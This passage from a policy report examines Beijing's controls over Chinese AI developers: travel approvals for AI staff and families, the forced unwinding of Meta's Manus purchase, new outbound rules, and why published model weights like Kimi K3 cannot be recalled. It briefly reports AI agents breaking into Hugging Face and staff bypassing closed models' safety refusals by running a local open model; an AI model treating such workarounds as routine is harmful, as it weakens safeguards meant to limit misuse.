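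It matters who ordered the restriction, because a company might hold passports to keep rivals from poaching its staff, and that would not be evidence of state control over releases. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer holding someone's passport from an exit ban. Only a ban that a competent authority has sent to the immigration service has legal force at the border. In practice, though, an engineer whose employer holds their passport is about as restricted as one under an exit ban.

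### Approval to travel in 2026

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that, by May 2026, government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China had long restricted travel by scientists in sensitive fields and executives of state-owned companies. Nusca pointed out that applying such restrictions to private AI companies was new, and that it wasn't clear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role.

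On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, whose work officials considered important to national security, now needed approval to travel too, even for short trips. According to a Taiwanese summary, Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), Bloomberg said this wasn't a total ban and it wasn't known whether the rule covered every restricted person's family. Officials planned to add more people over time. InternetUA's summary adds that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the family requirement.

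Bloomberg's reports are more credible than an anonymous post because they cite several people and fit the direction of published policy. But they leave the legal basis for the travel approvals unclear. Article 4 of Order 841 covers citizens who have broken a rule, and a spouse doesn't break one by wanting to spend a week in Thailand. The approvals may rest on the older national-security power or on unwritten pressure.

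The reason for including families is also uncertain. A second article in Newtalk reported speculation that officials wanted to stop whole families from fleeing, but it named no source. This motive is plausible because a researcher whose children must stay in China has a strong reason to return. A stated aim of preventing technology leaks would also explain the rule, even if officials did not expect families to flee soon.

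### Making leaks a national-security offence

The idea of making leaks of AI technology a national-security offence came up in talks in summer 2026, but the evidence for this is thin. Only one of Reuters' sources mentioned it, according to The Straits Times, and the report didn't suggest that officials had decided anything.

Writing the travel controls into law would take some drafting. The National Security Law of 2015 sets out broad duties but leaves prison terms to the Criminal Law. Legislators could amend the Criminal Law, or officials could classify some AI technology as a state secret. Passing state secrets to foreigners can already lead to life imprisonment, while stealing a company's trade secrets normally carries at most ten years.

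The effect of a law against leaks would depend on how it defined a leak. It would clearly cover an engineer who secretly uploaded the weights of an unreleased model. If it covered any proprietary technology, it might also apply to a researcher who explained a training method in conversation at a conference abroad. Chinese developers publish detailed technical papers, so their staff would need to know which facts were still secret. If they couldn't tell, they would probably say and publish less, and the state would lose some of the shared learning that it values in open source.

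The prospect of many years in prison would deter most employees from posting a model their company had agreed to hold back, but it might not deter someone who had already left China or who believed nobody could trace the upload.

### What travel controls add to the state's power

Travel controls are most useful against a founder who is thinking about defying officials. Suppose MOFCOM has asked a company to hold back a model and the founder wants to publish it anyway. If the founder can travel freely, the safest plan is to fly to Singapore with the family and have the upload start after they land. Requiring the whole family to get approval makes this much harder, and the request to travel might warn officials that something is wrong.

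The controls also support the informal pressure that officials already use. A founder who can't leave China has to take officials' calls, attend their meetings and face the consequences of refusing a request. Officials also learn about job offers and possible deals from reports on foreign contacts.

Refusing travel approval becomes a weaker punishment once everyone important needs approval to travel. Officials can threaten to take away a founder's freedom to travel only if the founder still has some. If they have already refused several of the founder's trips, an exit ban under Article 4 changes little, and they would have to threaten something worse, such as prosecution. Officials who want to reward cooperation would do better to approve most trips.

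Travel controls don't prevent someone inside China from uploading a model's weights. Uploading K3's weights over a fast connection takes less time than a flight from Beijing to Singapore. Founders and leading researchers are the most likely to need travel approval, but a junior engineer who maintains the company's servers may have just as much access to the files. To stop that engineer, the company would need to limit who can copy a checkpoint and watch for large transfers. Officials could order these measures, but they would be relying on the company's own security.

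Travel controls also do little to stop people who are already abroad. A Chinese developer's employee in Singapore with access to the company's servers could publish a checkpoint without crossing a border. Officials could still pressure the employee's relatives in China or refuse to let the employee leave again after a visit home. But an employee who expected to be barred from leaving could stay in Singapore.

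## AI companies that move abroad

Founders can try to escape Chinese regulators by moving their whole company abroad. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to Meta. Beijing made the two companies undo the sale. This case is the best evidence of how much power Beijing has over an AI company that has already left, although the dispute was about who owned Manus rather than the release of a model.

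### How a company relocates

Founders usually start by registering a parent company in Singapore or a tax haven such as the Cayman Islands. Foreign investors buy shares in the parent, which controls a Chinese company that employs the engineers. Bankers call such a business a red chip. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that startups use foreign structures to raise money worldwide and operate under looser rules on exports and data, while keeping access to Chinese engineers and customers.

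If the founders want to leave China completely, the Chinese company transfers its code, patents and model weights to the foreign parent. Some engineers move abroad and the others lose their jobs. The founders then close the Chinese office.

| Step | What officials lose | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a foreign parent | Very little | Power over the Chinese company and its staff |
| Transferring the technology | A Chinese owner they can give orders to | A claim that the transfer was an illegal export |
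| Moving the staff | Everyday power over those who leave | Pressure through relatives and visits home |
| Closing the Chinese office | Premises to inspect and services to suspend | A claim over technology developed in China |

Registering a parent company abroad barely weakens Chinese jurisdiction. MiniMax has a listed parent registered in the Cayman Islands, but its main offices are in Shanghai, where officials can visit them. Jurisdiction weakens much more when the engineers and computers leave China. If a company trains its next model in Singapore and uploads the weights from there, China's Ministry of Commerce would find it hard to argue that anyone exported them from China.

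Chinese officials still have some power over the founders. Most remain Chinese citizens, at least at first, and need a Chinese consulate to renew their passports. They could take another nationality, but China doesn't recognise dual citizenship, so they would then need permission to visit their parents there. Officials can also still investigate the company's early technology, because its engineers developed it in China.

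### Manus moves to Singapore

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. A Singapore company with almost the same name followed around 2023, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. The founders therefore had a foreign company about two years before they launched Manus on 6 March 2025.

That spring the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round for Manus. The investment prompted a US Treasury inquiry, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). Since January 2025, the United States has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies, so Manus had reasons unrelated to Beijing to look less Chinese.

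Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and it laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Chambers cites press reports that most of the Chinese staff moved to Singapore, so it isn't clear how many lost their jobs. By December, Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. It said its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

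### The sale to Meta and Beijing's review

On 29 December 2025, Manus announced it was joining Meta. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Ten days later, MOFCOM said it would investigate whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and foreign investment (Liao 2026, *China to Look Into Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*).

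In March officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then kept them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. They could not return to Singapore, where their colleagues went on working at Meta's offices. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal exit ban, and MOFCOM said on 2 April that it knew nothing about the matter.

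The planning ministry's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus on 27 April and ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. The one-sentence announcement gave no reasons and didn't name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The announcement referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project", which the law firm O'Melveny read as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese technology rather than the Singapore company.

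Chambers reconstructs how Chinese law could cover an American company buying a Singaporean one. The Foreign Investment Law applies to investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". The review rules cover investments that give a foreigner control of key technologies or important internet services. If Manus was still essentially a Chinese project, Meta had indirectly bought control of one. Officials never confirmed this reasoning, and nobody could test it in court because Chinese law makes review decisions final.

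Officials may have relied on the investment review because the export rules fit the case poorly. The catalogue's entry on AI interfaces covered only those designed for Chinese and minority languages, and Manus sold mainly to foreigners. MOFCOM never publicly found that the company had broken an export rule.

### How the parties undid the sale

Meta already owned Manus when Beijing ordered the sale reversed. Beijing set a preliminary deadline of several weeks for reversing the sale and restoring Manus's Chinese assets, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*, but the process took about four months.

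By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion towards buying the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy it for $2 billion.

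On 11 August, Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data some users had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Users could save a copy first and restore it two days later. Manus resumed independent operations around the start of September under its original founders.

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that Beijing planned to let the founders travel again, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September when Manus launched a new version of its product. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that officials had lifted the restrictions on Xiao and Ji.

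Manus announced a new funding round of more than $500 million on 8 October, which valued it at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had reportedly paid. Its owners are now mostly Chinese investors. It may set up a joint venture in China and list in Hong Kong. A source cited in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) said the company wouldn't begin the listing process before 2027. In early December it still had about 100 employees in Singapore, and it was also recruiting in Beijing and building a product for Chinese users.

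### Beijing's power over a company that has left

The Manus case shows that Beijing can get a sale reversed even after a company has moved its headquarters, closed its Chinese offices and joined an American group. China's power over a foreign deal usually comes from the target's business in China. When Chinese authorities stopped Japan's SoftBank from buying the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB in 2026, for example, the two companies considered leaving the Chinese operations out of the sale, an option Manus did not have because it had no operations left in China.

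But officials had several advantages in the Manus case. The founders came to Beijing when officials called them, so officials could keep them there. Meta had a reason to cooperate, since advertisers in China supplied roughly a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Tencent and other investors were also willing to buy the company back, so nobody had to lose much. Officials would have had a harder time if the founders had stayed in Singapore and the buyer had earned nothing in China.

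The Manus case is much weaker evidence about open-weight releases. Meta could return its shares in the company and get its money back, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Even the sale was hard to reverse completely. Chambers doubts that companies can cleanly separate data, teams and systems after merging them, and Meta's engineers still knew what they had learned in the months before June.

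Beijing prohibited the Manus sale 119 days after the company announced it. That would have been far too slow to stop the release of Kimi K3's weights, which came out eleven days after the model's launch. The three stages of a full investment review can take 105 working days, or 21 weeks, and officials may extend the last one.

Manus was also an unusual target because it built its agent on other companies' language models and had no frontier model of its own to publish.

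### ByteDance and HeyGen

ByteDance's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, but its founder's roots, much of its staff and its largest business are in China. Because ByteDance never left China in practice, MOFCOM didn't need to stretch the law in 2020 to make it seek a licence to export TikTok's technology.

HeyGen, which makes AI video software, left China much more completely. It began in Shenzhen in 2020 and later moved to Los Angeles, closed its Chinese company, and asked its Chinese investors to sell their shares to Americans. In 2024, Benchmark led a $60 million investment in HeyGen, a year before backing Manus. Beijing did not publicly object at the time.

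HeyGen may have avoided trouble because it left earlier, when officials worried less about AI companies moving abroad. It was also smaller than Manus and didn't sell itself to a large American company. Its departure doesn't prove that AI companies can safely move abroad now. In July 2026 The Straits Times reported that China had investigated Manus and other AI startups that had moved abroad to see whether they had broken export control laws. It didn't name the other startups.

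### New rules on moving companies and technology

The State Council published Order 837, a general regulation on outbound investment, on 1 June 2026, and it took effect a month later. Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that China had previously governed such investment through ministry rules, which carry less legal weight. The State Council had approved the text on 17 April, ten days before the Manus decision, so the regulation was not a response to that decision. But officials had been investigating Manus since January and may have had the case in mind.

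Order 837 applies to individuals living in China as well as to companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Beijing tightens outbound investment rules with security focus* (2026), so a startup founder can't avoid it by setting up the foreign parent company personally. The order also bans indirect transfers of restricted technology through staff postings or training, as investingLive (2026) reported. If engineers move to Singapore and rebuild a restricted system from memory, officials could treat their move as a banned transfer.

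Penalties include fines, forced sale of the foreign investment and limits on future investment abroad, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A forced sale could hurt a founder badly, but if all the assets were abroad, Beijing would need the founder, a foreign court or a buyer to cooperate to enforce it.

### Limits on foreign money

Foreign investors often want a startup to have a foreign parent, so limits on foreign investment also affect whether companies leave. In April 2026 Beijing was considering a rule that would require Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking American investment, and it had warned Moonshot and ByteDance, according to a Bloomberg report that Fortune (2026) cited. The Straits Times' July report said officials had brought up new limits on who could fund AI startups, though only one source mentioned this. Neither report described a final rule.

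The securities regulator has also made red-chip structures less attractive. It told some law firms that it would not approve red-chip companies' plans to list outside mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). Early investors usually get their money back through a listing or a sale, and after the Manus decision, an American fund that backs a red-chip AI startup has to worry that either could be blocked.

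### Changes of owner or controller

MOFCOM's Announcement 48 closes part of the gap in the export rules that Manus exposed. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with the ministry before a party outside China becomes the owner or "actual controller" of a listed domestic technology. Of the four cases in which MOFCOM requires registration, this is the only one that doesn't depend on anyone selling or licensing the technology itself.

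Suppose a founder in Beijing has built an agent system that is on the draft list. If the founder's Chinese company transfers the code to the founder's own Singapore company, it must register the transfer because the technology has a new foreign owner, even though the same person is in charge. A sale of the Singapore parent to an American company would also require registration, even if the code stayed with a subsidiary in Beijing, because the technology would have a new foreign controller.

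A sale like Manus's is harder to classify. By December 2025 the company had been in Singapore for several months, and its lawyers could have argued that the technology was no longer "domestic", a word the main text of the announcement doesn't define. Judging by the Manus decision, officials would probably look at where engineers had developed the technology.

The clause gives officials notice of a change in control but no power to veto it. They could use that notice to start an investment review before a sale closes, instead of ordering the parties to undo it afterwards. Because the announcement excludes public technology, an open-weight developer could transfer its published models to a foreign parent without registering them. It would still have to register unpublished checkpoints that met one of the thresholds, and those are the ones whose transfer Beijing might want to stop.

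### Staying in China or starting abroad

Duncan Clark, chair of the consultancy BDA China, expects founders to learn from Manus that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Some evidence supports this. Li (2026) reported in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that closer scrutiny of foreign capital was pushing more companies to take apart their offshore structures. But these companies mostly want permission to list, and many may never have planned to move their staff.

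Manus now has mainly Chinese owners and is hiring in Beijing, but officials forced the change of ownership, so this is weak evidence of what other founders would choose. Its funding round is better evidence, because a startup that can raise $500 million from mostly Chinese investors has less need to move abroad for funding, though it may still want to move to get chips.

Clark's advice could also lead founders to avoid starting in China. Fortune suggested that they might set up in Singapore or America from the start, because moving later invites scrutiny when they try to sell or list the company. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* described a chilling effect on Chinese founders. Both claims are plausible, but neither source counted the companies that had started abroad for this reason. Counting them would be difficult because a startup that never registers in China leaves no Chinese record of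 the decision.

For now, the controls probably keep more frontier developers in China than they drive out. DeepSeek, Moonshot and their rivals have large teams and many of their investors and customers in China, so they would find it much harder to leave than Manus did with about a hundred people. The risk to Beijing comes from the next generation of founders. If Chinese engineers start a company in Singapore and train a frontier model there, they can publish its weights without asking MOFCOM, and they need not use any technology developed in China. Officials could still pressure the founders personally, but they would have no company in China to give orders to.

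## How published weights spread and why copies cannot be recalled

Within hours of a release, people in many countries have their own copies of the weights, and nobody has a list of them. Beijing could get the sale of Manus reversed because one buyer held the company and could hand it back, but published weights have no single holder. Companies have tried several times since 2023 to withdraw weights or contain a leak, and working copies survived each time. A withdrawal can still make a model harder to find and riskier for a business to rely on.

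### Kimi K3's first day

Moonshot published K3's weights at 11 p.m. Beijing time on 27 July 2026. Within half an hour the model had more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face, and the site's chief executive called it the fastest start yet, according to 财联社's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026). Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, which sell AI computing outside China, announced the same day that they could run K3, as did Alibaba's cloud business and Huawei's Ascend chip unit.

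Running such a large model takes preparation, so some of these companies probably received technical details, or even the weights, before the public did. If any had the weights, a last-minute order to cancel the upload would have had to reach them too.

Fear of losing a model gives people a reason to copy it. 智东西's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”* quoted the founder of OsmanticAI, an American startup, who called K3 a "local Fable 5", after a closed Anthropic model. The founder urged people to download it so that nobody could ever take it away. Rumours of a ban or a recall would probably lead to more copies.

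Hugging Face's counter showed 99,214 downloads of K3 on 28 July, according to *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026), a reading list kept by one of the site's users. By 20 August, NVIDIA (2026) was offering K3 on its own developer platform.

### How long a copy takes

The minimum time to copy a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

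At four bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, moves that much in

(1.4 × 10¹²) × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

K3's actual files are slightly larger, at the 1.56 terabytes that Willison reported.

| Connection | 1.4 TB (four bits per parameter) | 1.56 TB (K3's actual files) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 31 hours | 35 hours |
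| 1 gigabit per second | 3.1 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1.9 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Real downloads are slower because many people share the host's servers. But even at a tenth of its full speed, a 10-gigabit connection would download all of K3 in three and a half hours.

Probably few of the 99,214 downloads were complete copies. That many copies would total about 155,000 terabytes, and sending them in one day would take an average of 14 terabits per second for a single model. Hugging Face's counter usually records requests for a small settings file, so people can add to the count without downloading any weights. If only 1% of the downloads were complete, about 1,000 copies of K3 existed a day after its release.

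Suppose officials could contact every holder, and each had a 99% chance of deleting the files. If the holders decide independently, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power of the number of holders. With 10 holders it is 90%, with 100 it is 37%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. A recall might succeed in the first few minutes, but it would almost certainly fail by the next day. In practice, officials couldn't contact every holder. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, people can run an open model on any suitable hardware, so no central source of data shows everywhere it has gone.

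### Mirrors and compressed versions

The simplest kind of copy is a mirror, an unchanged set of the developer's files that someone else stores. Developers often make the first mirrors themselves. Moonshot AI has a page for K3 on GitCode, a Chinese host, as well as on Hugging Face and ModelScope. Users make more, as in *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, where a Hugging Face account copied an earlier Moonshot model whose weights fill 62 files.

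Hugging Face could delete every copy of a model on its site, even if there were ten. A copy on a university's own disks is safer. A torrent is also safer, because users download pieces of the file from one another, not from a central server that someone could shut down.

Users also compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. At two bits per weight, K3 would need about 0.7 terabytes but would make more mistakes. Many compressed models use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published in August, gives a count of 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54.

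Compression makes a recall harder because it changes the file's contents. A host can find exact copies by comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from each file. A compressed version has a different fingerprint, so the host would have to find it by name or by testing it.

Private copies are even harder to find. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to analyse the attackers' code with the leading closed models, which refused because of their safety rules. The staff instead ran a compressed copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The public learned of that copy only because Hugging Face wrote about it, and Z.ai could not switch it off.

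### Fine-tuned models and adapters

Fine-tuning means training a published model further on new data. The resulting model has its own weights and often its own name, and its owner may never publish it. For example, the coding company Cursor built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. A recall of the Chinese model would also have to cover Composer, which customers know under a different name.

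Many users make an adapter instead, a small file that adjusts a model's behaviour. An adapter doesn't contain the original weights and is useless without them. This matters for reading the statistics, because most "derivatives" of Chinese models are adapters. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, breaks down the 134,553 derivatives of Qwen that it counted:

| Kind of derivative | Number | Share |
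|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 94,320 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models | 28,908 | 21% |
| Compressed models | 9,564 | 7% |
| Other | 1,761 | 1% |

Probably fewer than a third of these derivatives contain a full set of weights, but that still leaves tens of thousands that would work even if Alibaba deleted every original. The dataset lists far fewer compressed models than Hugging Face's August report does, perhaps because the dataset relies on labels that uploaders often leave out.

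A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, as DeepSeek did for the six small models it released alongside R1. A recall of K3 would not affect small models already trained on its answers.

### Current counts for Chinese models

In August 2026 Alibaba said its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads and 151,448 derivatives. Both download totals could be right. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) explained that Alibaba's total covers all platforms since the first Qwen model, while Hugging Face's covers only its own site in the first seven months of 2026. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* treated the difference as a sign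 that Alibaba's figures were inflated.

A narrower count gives a much lower total. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and found 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models.

New derivatives of Qwen appear at a steady rate of 180 to 210 a day, according to the Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. People evidently keep building on models long after the launch publicity has faded.

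Figures for single models vary enormously. The table combines the K3 figure in *AI Trends 2026-07* with numbers from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* and Hugging Face's *Collections* page. The counts come from different dates, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Downloads on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, 27-billion-parameter version | 7.67 million |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 2.45 million |
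| GLM-5.3, released on 4 September 2026 | 410,100 in about its first week |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4-trillion-parameter version | 27,000 |

The smaller Qwen3.8 model had 284 times as many downloads as the larger one. K3's download count is surprisingly high for a model of its size, and automated requests probably account for much of it.

The share of downloads that don't come from the developer's own page may be the most useful figure for judging a recall. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by the AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, traced copies back to their original models and found that 38% of Qwen downloads in September were of versions posted by other accounts. If Alibaba had deleted its own pages that month, the people downloading those versions might not have noticed.

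### Attempts to withdraw weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. A week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent of about 235 gigabytes. Over the next few weeks Meta asked Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub to remove copies and download tools, and the companies took some down, but the torrent went on working. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop.

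Meta's demands had some effect. LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, so companies that wanted to sell a product had good reason to avoid the leaked weights. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially, which made the leaked models much less important.

Microsoft acted faster with WizardLM-2, removing two versions within about a day of their publication on 15 April 2024. Its researchers explained that they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied both versions and soon uploaded them again. The Apache 2.0 licence gave them irrevocable permission to copy and redistribute the models, so Microsoft had little legal basis for objecting. Providers on OpenRouter were still selling access to the larger version a year later. But Microsoft never published a planned third version, with 70 billion parameters.

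Copies also survived two later withdrawals. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, nearly two years after releasing it. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until their developers switched to a copy hosted elsewhere. In September 2025 Microsoft took down the largest version of VibeVoice, which imitates human speech, after finding that people had misused the software. Copies were soon back on Hugging Face.

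| Model | How soon the company acted | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Within weeks of the leak | The torrent, and copies on private machines |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | About a day after release | Mirrors of both published versions, and paid access |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2024) | Nearly two years after release | Mirrors and thousands of derivatives |
| VibeVoice (2025) | Less than two weeks after release | Mirrors of the withdrawn version |

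No well-documented case exists of Chinese officials ordering a developer to recall a major language model, so the evidence on recalls comes from companies that could at most threaten to sue. Beijing could press holders in China much harder than those companies could, but it would have no such power over most holders abroad, and one copy abroad is enough for the model to start spreading again.

These models were also much smaller than K3. WizardLM-2's larger version took up about 280 gigabytes, less than a fifth of K3's size, so more people could store it. Volunteers sometimes stop keeping very large files. John1604, a Hugging Face user, announced the deletion of a compressed copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that took up nearly a terabyte, because few people had downloaded it and the account was running out of storage. People might try harder to keep a model that had been withdrawn, since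 they could not download the original again.

### Hardware as a limit on surviving copies

A copy is of little use to someone who can't run it. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more AI chips for K3, though a smaller system can hold the model. Dell's page for K3 lists one compatible server, the XE9780, which has eight Nvidia B300 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. That totals about 2.3 terabytes, enough for K3's 1.56 terabytes and some working space. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most individuals can't afford that, but a well-funded criminal group could, and a foreign government certainly could.

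An attacker could also rent hardware by the hour to run the model. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and watch for abuse, which might stop some attackers after a recall has failed. But these checks don't depend on the developer withdrawing the model, and a customer can rename a private copy.

Hardware limits may also weaken as chips get cheaper and programmers find better ways to compress models. GGUF versions of models as large as K3 can already run from ordinary memory on a computer without AI chips, though far too slowly for most work. Someone who keeps K3's files today may find them much easier to use in five years.

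### Updates and newer models

The developer of a withdrawn model would probably stop improving it. Users would get no fixes from the company for bugs or weak safeguards, and the model's knowledge would go out of date. Outsiders could still fine-tune it and write software to run it on new chips, as they have with LLaMA and Stable Diffusion. Outdated knowledge would only partly limit the model's use for hacking, because an attacker can give it documents about recently discovered flaws.

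Competition from newer models may do more than neglect does to make an old model unimportant. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that K3's successor was on Hugging Face, 101 days after K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a year after a model was withdrawn, the best open models could complete tasks about eight times as long as it could.

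If people stopped using a withdrawn model because they had a more capable one, that would be poor evidence that a recall had worked, since the dangerous ability would still be in circulation in the newer model. If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from releasing anything stronger, the withdrawn model might stay among the best available for longer, and people would have more reason to keep it.

An old model can remain dangerous after better ones are released. If K3 can break into a badly protected company network today, it will still be able to next year unless the company improves its defences. The danger falls as defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws, but many small organisations are slow to install the fixes.

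### What a recall could still achieve

A recall would mostly affect casual users and businesses. If the official page disappeared, a casual user might pick another model instead of searching for a mirror. Anyone who found one would have to trust a stranger's files, which might be incomplete or secretly altered. Experienced users could compare the files with checksums saved from the original page, but most people wouldn't know how.

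Businesses have contracts and reputations to protect. Large providers need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3, so officials could press the company to end those agreements where the terms allow. The biggest sellers might then drop the model to avoid a lawsuit. This would matter for K3, because so few customers can run it themselves, but much less for models under freer licences. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek moved to such licences in 2025, releasing Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

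Chinese officials trying to withdraw a released model would have most success inside China, where hosts and cloud companies would probably obey quickly. Whether foreign platforms had to comply would depend on foreign law. Chinese banks and factories could therefore lose easy access to the model while foreign companies kept using it. If officials had acted because they feared attacks on Chinese networks, they would have made the model harder for Chinese defenders to get without stopping attackers abroad from using it.

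An early enough recall could slow a model's spread. If Moonshot had removed K3 after an hour, only people with fast connections would have had all the files, and compressed versions would have taken longer to appear. A delay of a few days might let a software company repair one serious flaw that the model was known to exploit, but it would be too short for thousands of organisations to secure their systems.

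Officials would gain most by blocking weights the developer had not yet uploaded, as the unreleased 70-billion-parameter version of WizardLM-2 shows. If a Chinese developer published a small version of a model first and people used it for serious attacks, officials could leave that version alone and focus on blocking the larger one.

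## Chinese weights on foreign platforms and the reach of Chinese law

Most people outside China get Chinese models from American companies. Beijing can order Alibaba to take a file off ModelScope, but to get one off Hugging Face it would have to persuade the company, win in an American court or threaten something the company needs. Chinese organisations have sent removal requests to GitHub, the American code-sharing site, since at least 2016. GitHub has typically blocked the pages only for users in China.

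### Where the hosts are based

| Host | Incorporated in | Business in China | Can Beijing give it orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | China (run by Alibaba) | Its main market | Yes |
| Hugging Face | United States | Very little, since China blocks the site | No |
| GitHub | United States (owned by Microsoft) | Many users, and a parent with thousands of staff there | Only about access in China |
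| Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | United States | Chinese data centres run by local partners | Only about their Chinese services |
| Fireworks and Baseten | United States | None known | No |
| Nebius | Netherlands | None known | No |

Hugging Face confirmed in 2023 that the Chinese government had blocked its site, and called the block "regrettable", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The company therefore has few Chinese customers to lose, but it depends on Chinese developers, whose models made up 41% of its downloads by August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO*. Beijing could threaten to make these developers publish only on ModelScope. If it did so, China would lose some of the foreign users it wants, and anyone could still copy the models from ModelScope to Hugging Face.

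The block might give officials some control over uploads. Freedom House notes that the government controls China's gateways to the global internet, so it could cut the connections that developers use to reach Hugging Face. But a developer could upload from servers it rents abroad.

GitHub is less important for weights because it normally rejects files larger than 100 megabytes. Developers mostly use it for code and link to weights hosted elsewhere. Its owner, Microsoft, has operated in China since 1992 and has more than 9,000 employees there, according to SpyTalk's *Huge China Data Dump Disappears*. That gives Beijing some leverage, though Microsoft's president told Congress in 2024 that China supplied only about 1.5% of the company's revenue.

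Cloud companies usually run a Chinese model from their own copy of the weights, so they could keep selling access even if every public host deleted the files.

### Deleting the developer's own page

The easiest order for Beijing to enforce is one requiring a developer to delete its own repository. Moonshot controls its Hugging Face account, so it could remove Kimi K3 in minutes without the host's permission, but copies in other people's accounts would stay up.

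The developer's control of its account would be more useful to officials before a release than after it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how Hugging Face lets developers require users to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. If officials insisted on this, the developer would have a list of the first people to download the weights, though users could give false names or pass the files to people not on the list.

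### What happens when China asks GitHub

GitHub accepts a government's takedown request only if it comes from an official agency, identifies the content and cites the law or court order that makes the content illegal. GitHub then tells the user, who can appeal, and limits the block to the country concerned where possible. It also publishes the request in an online archive.

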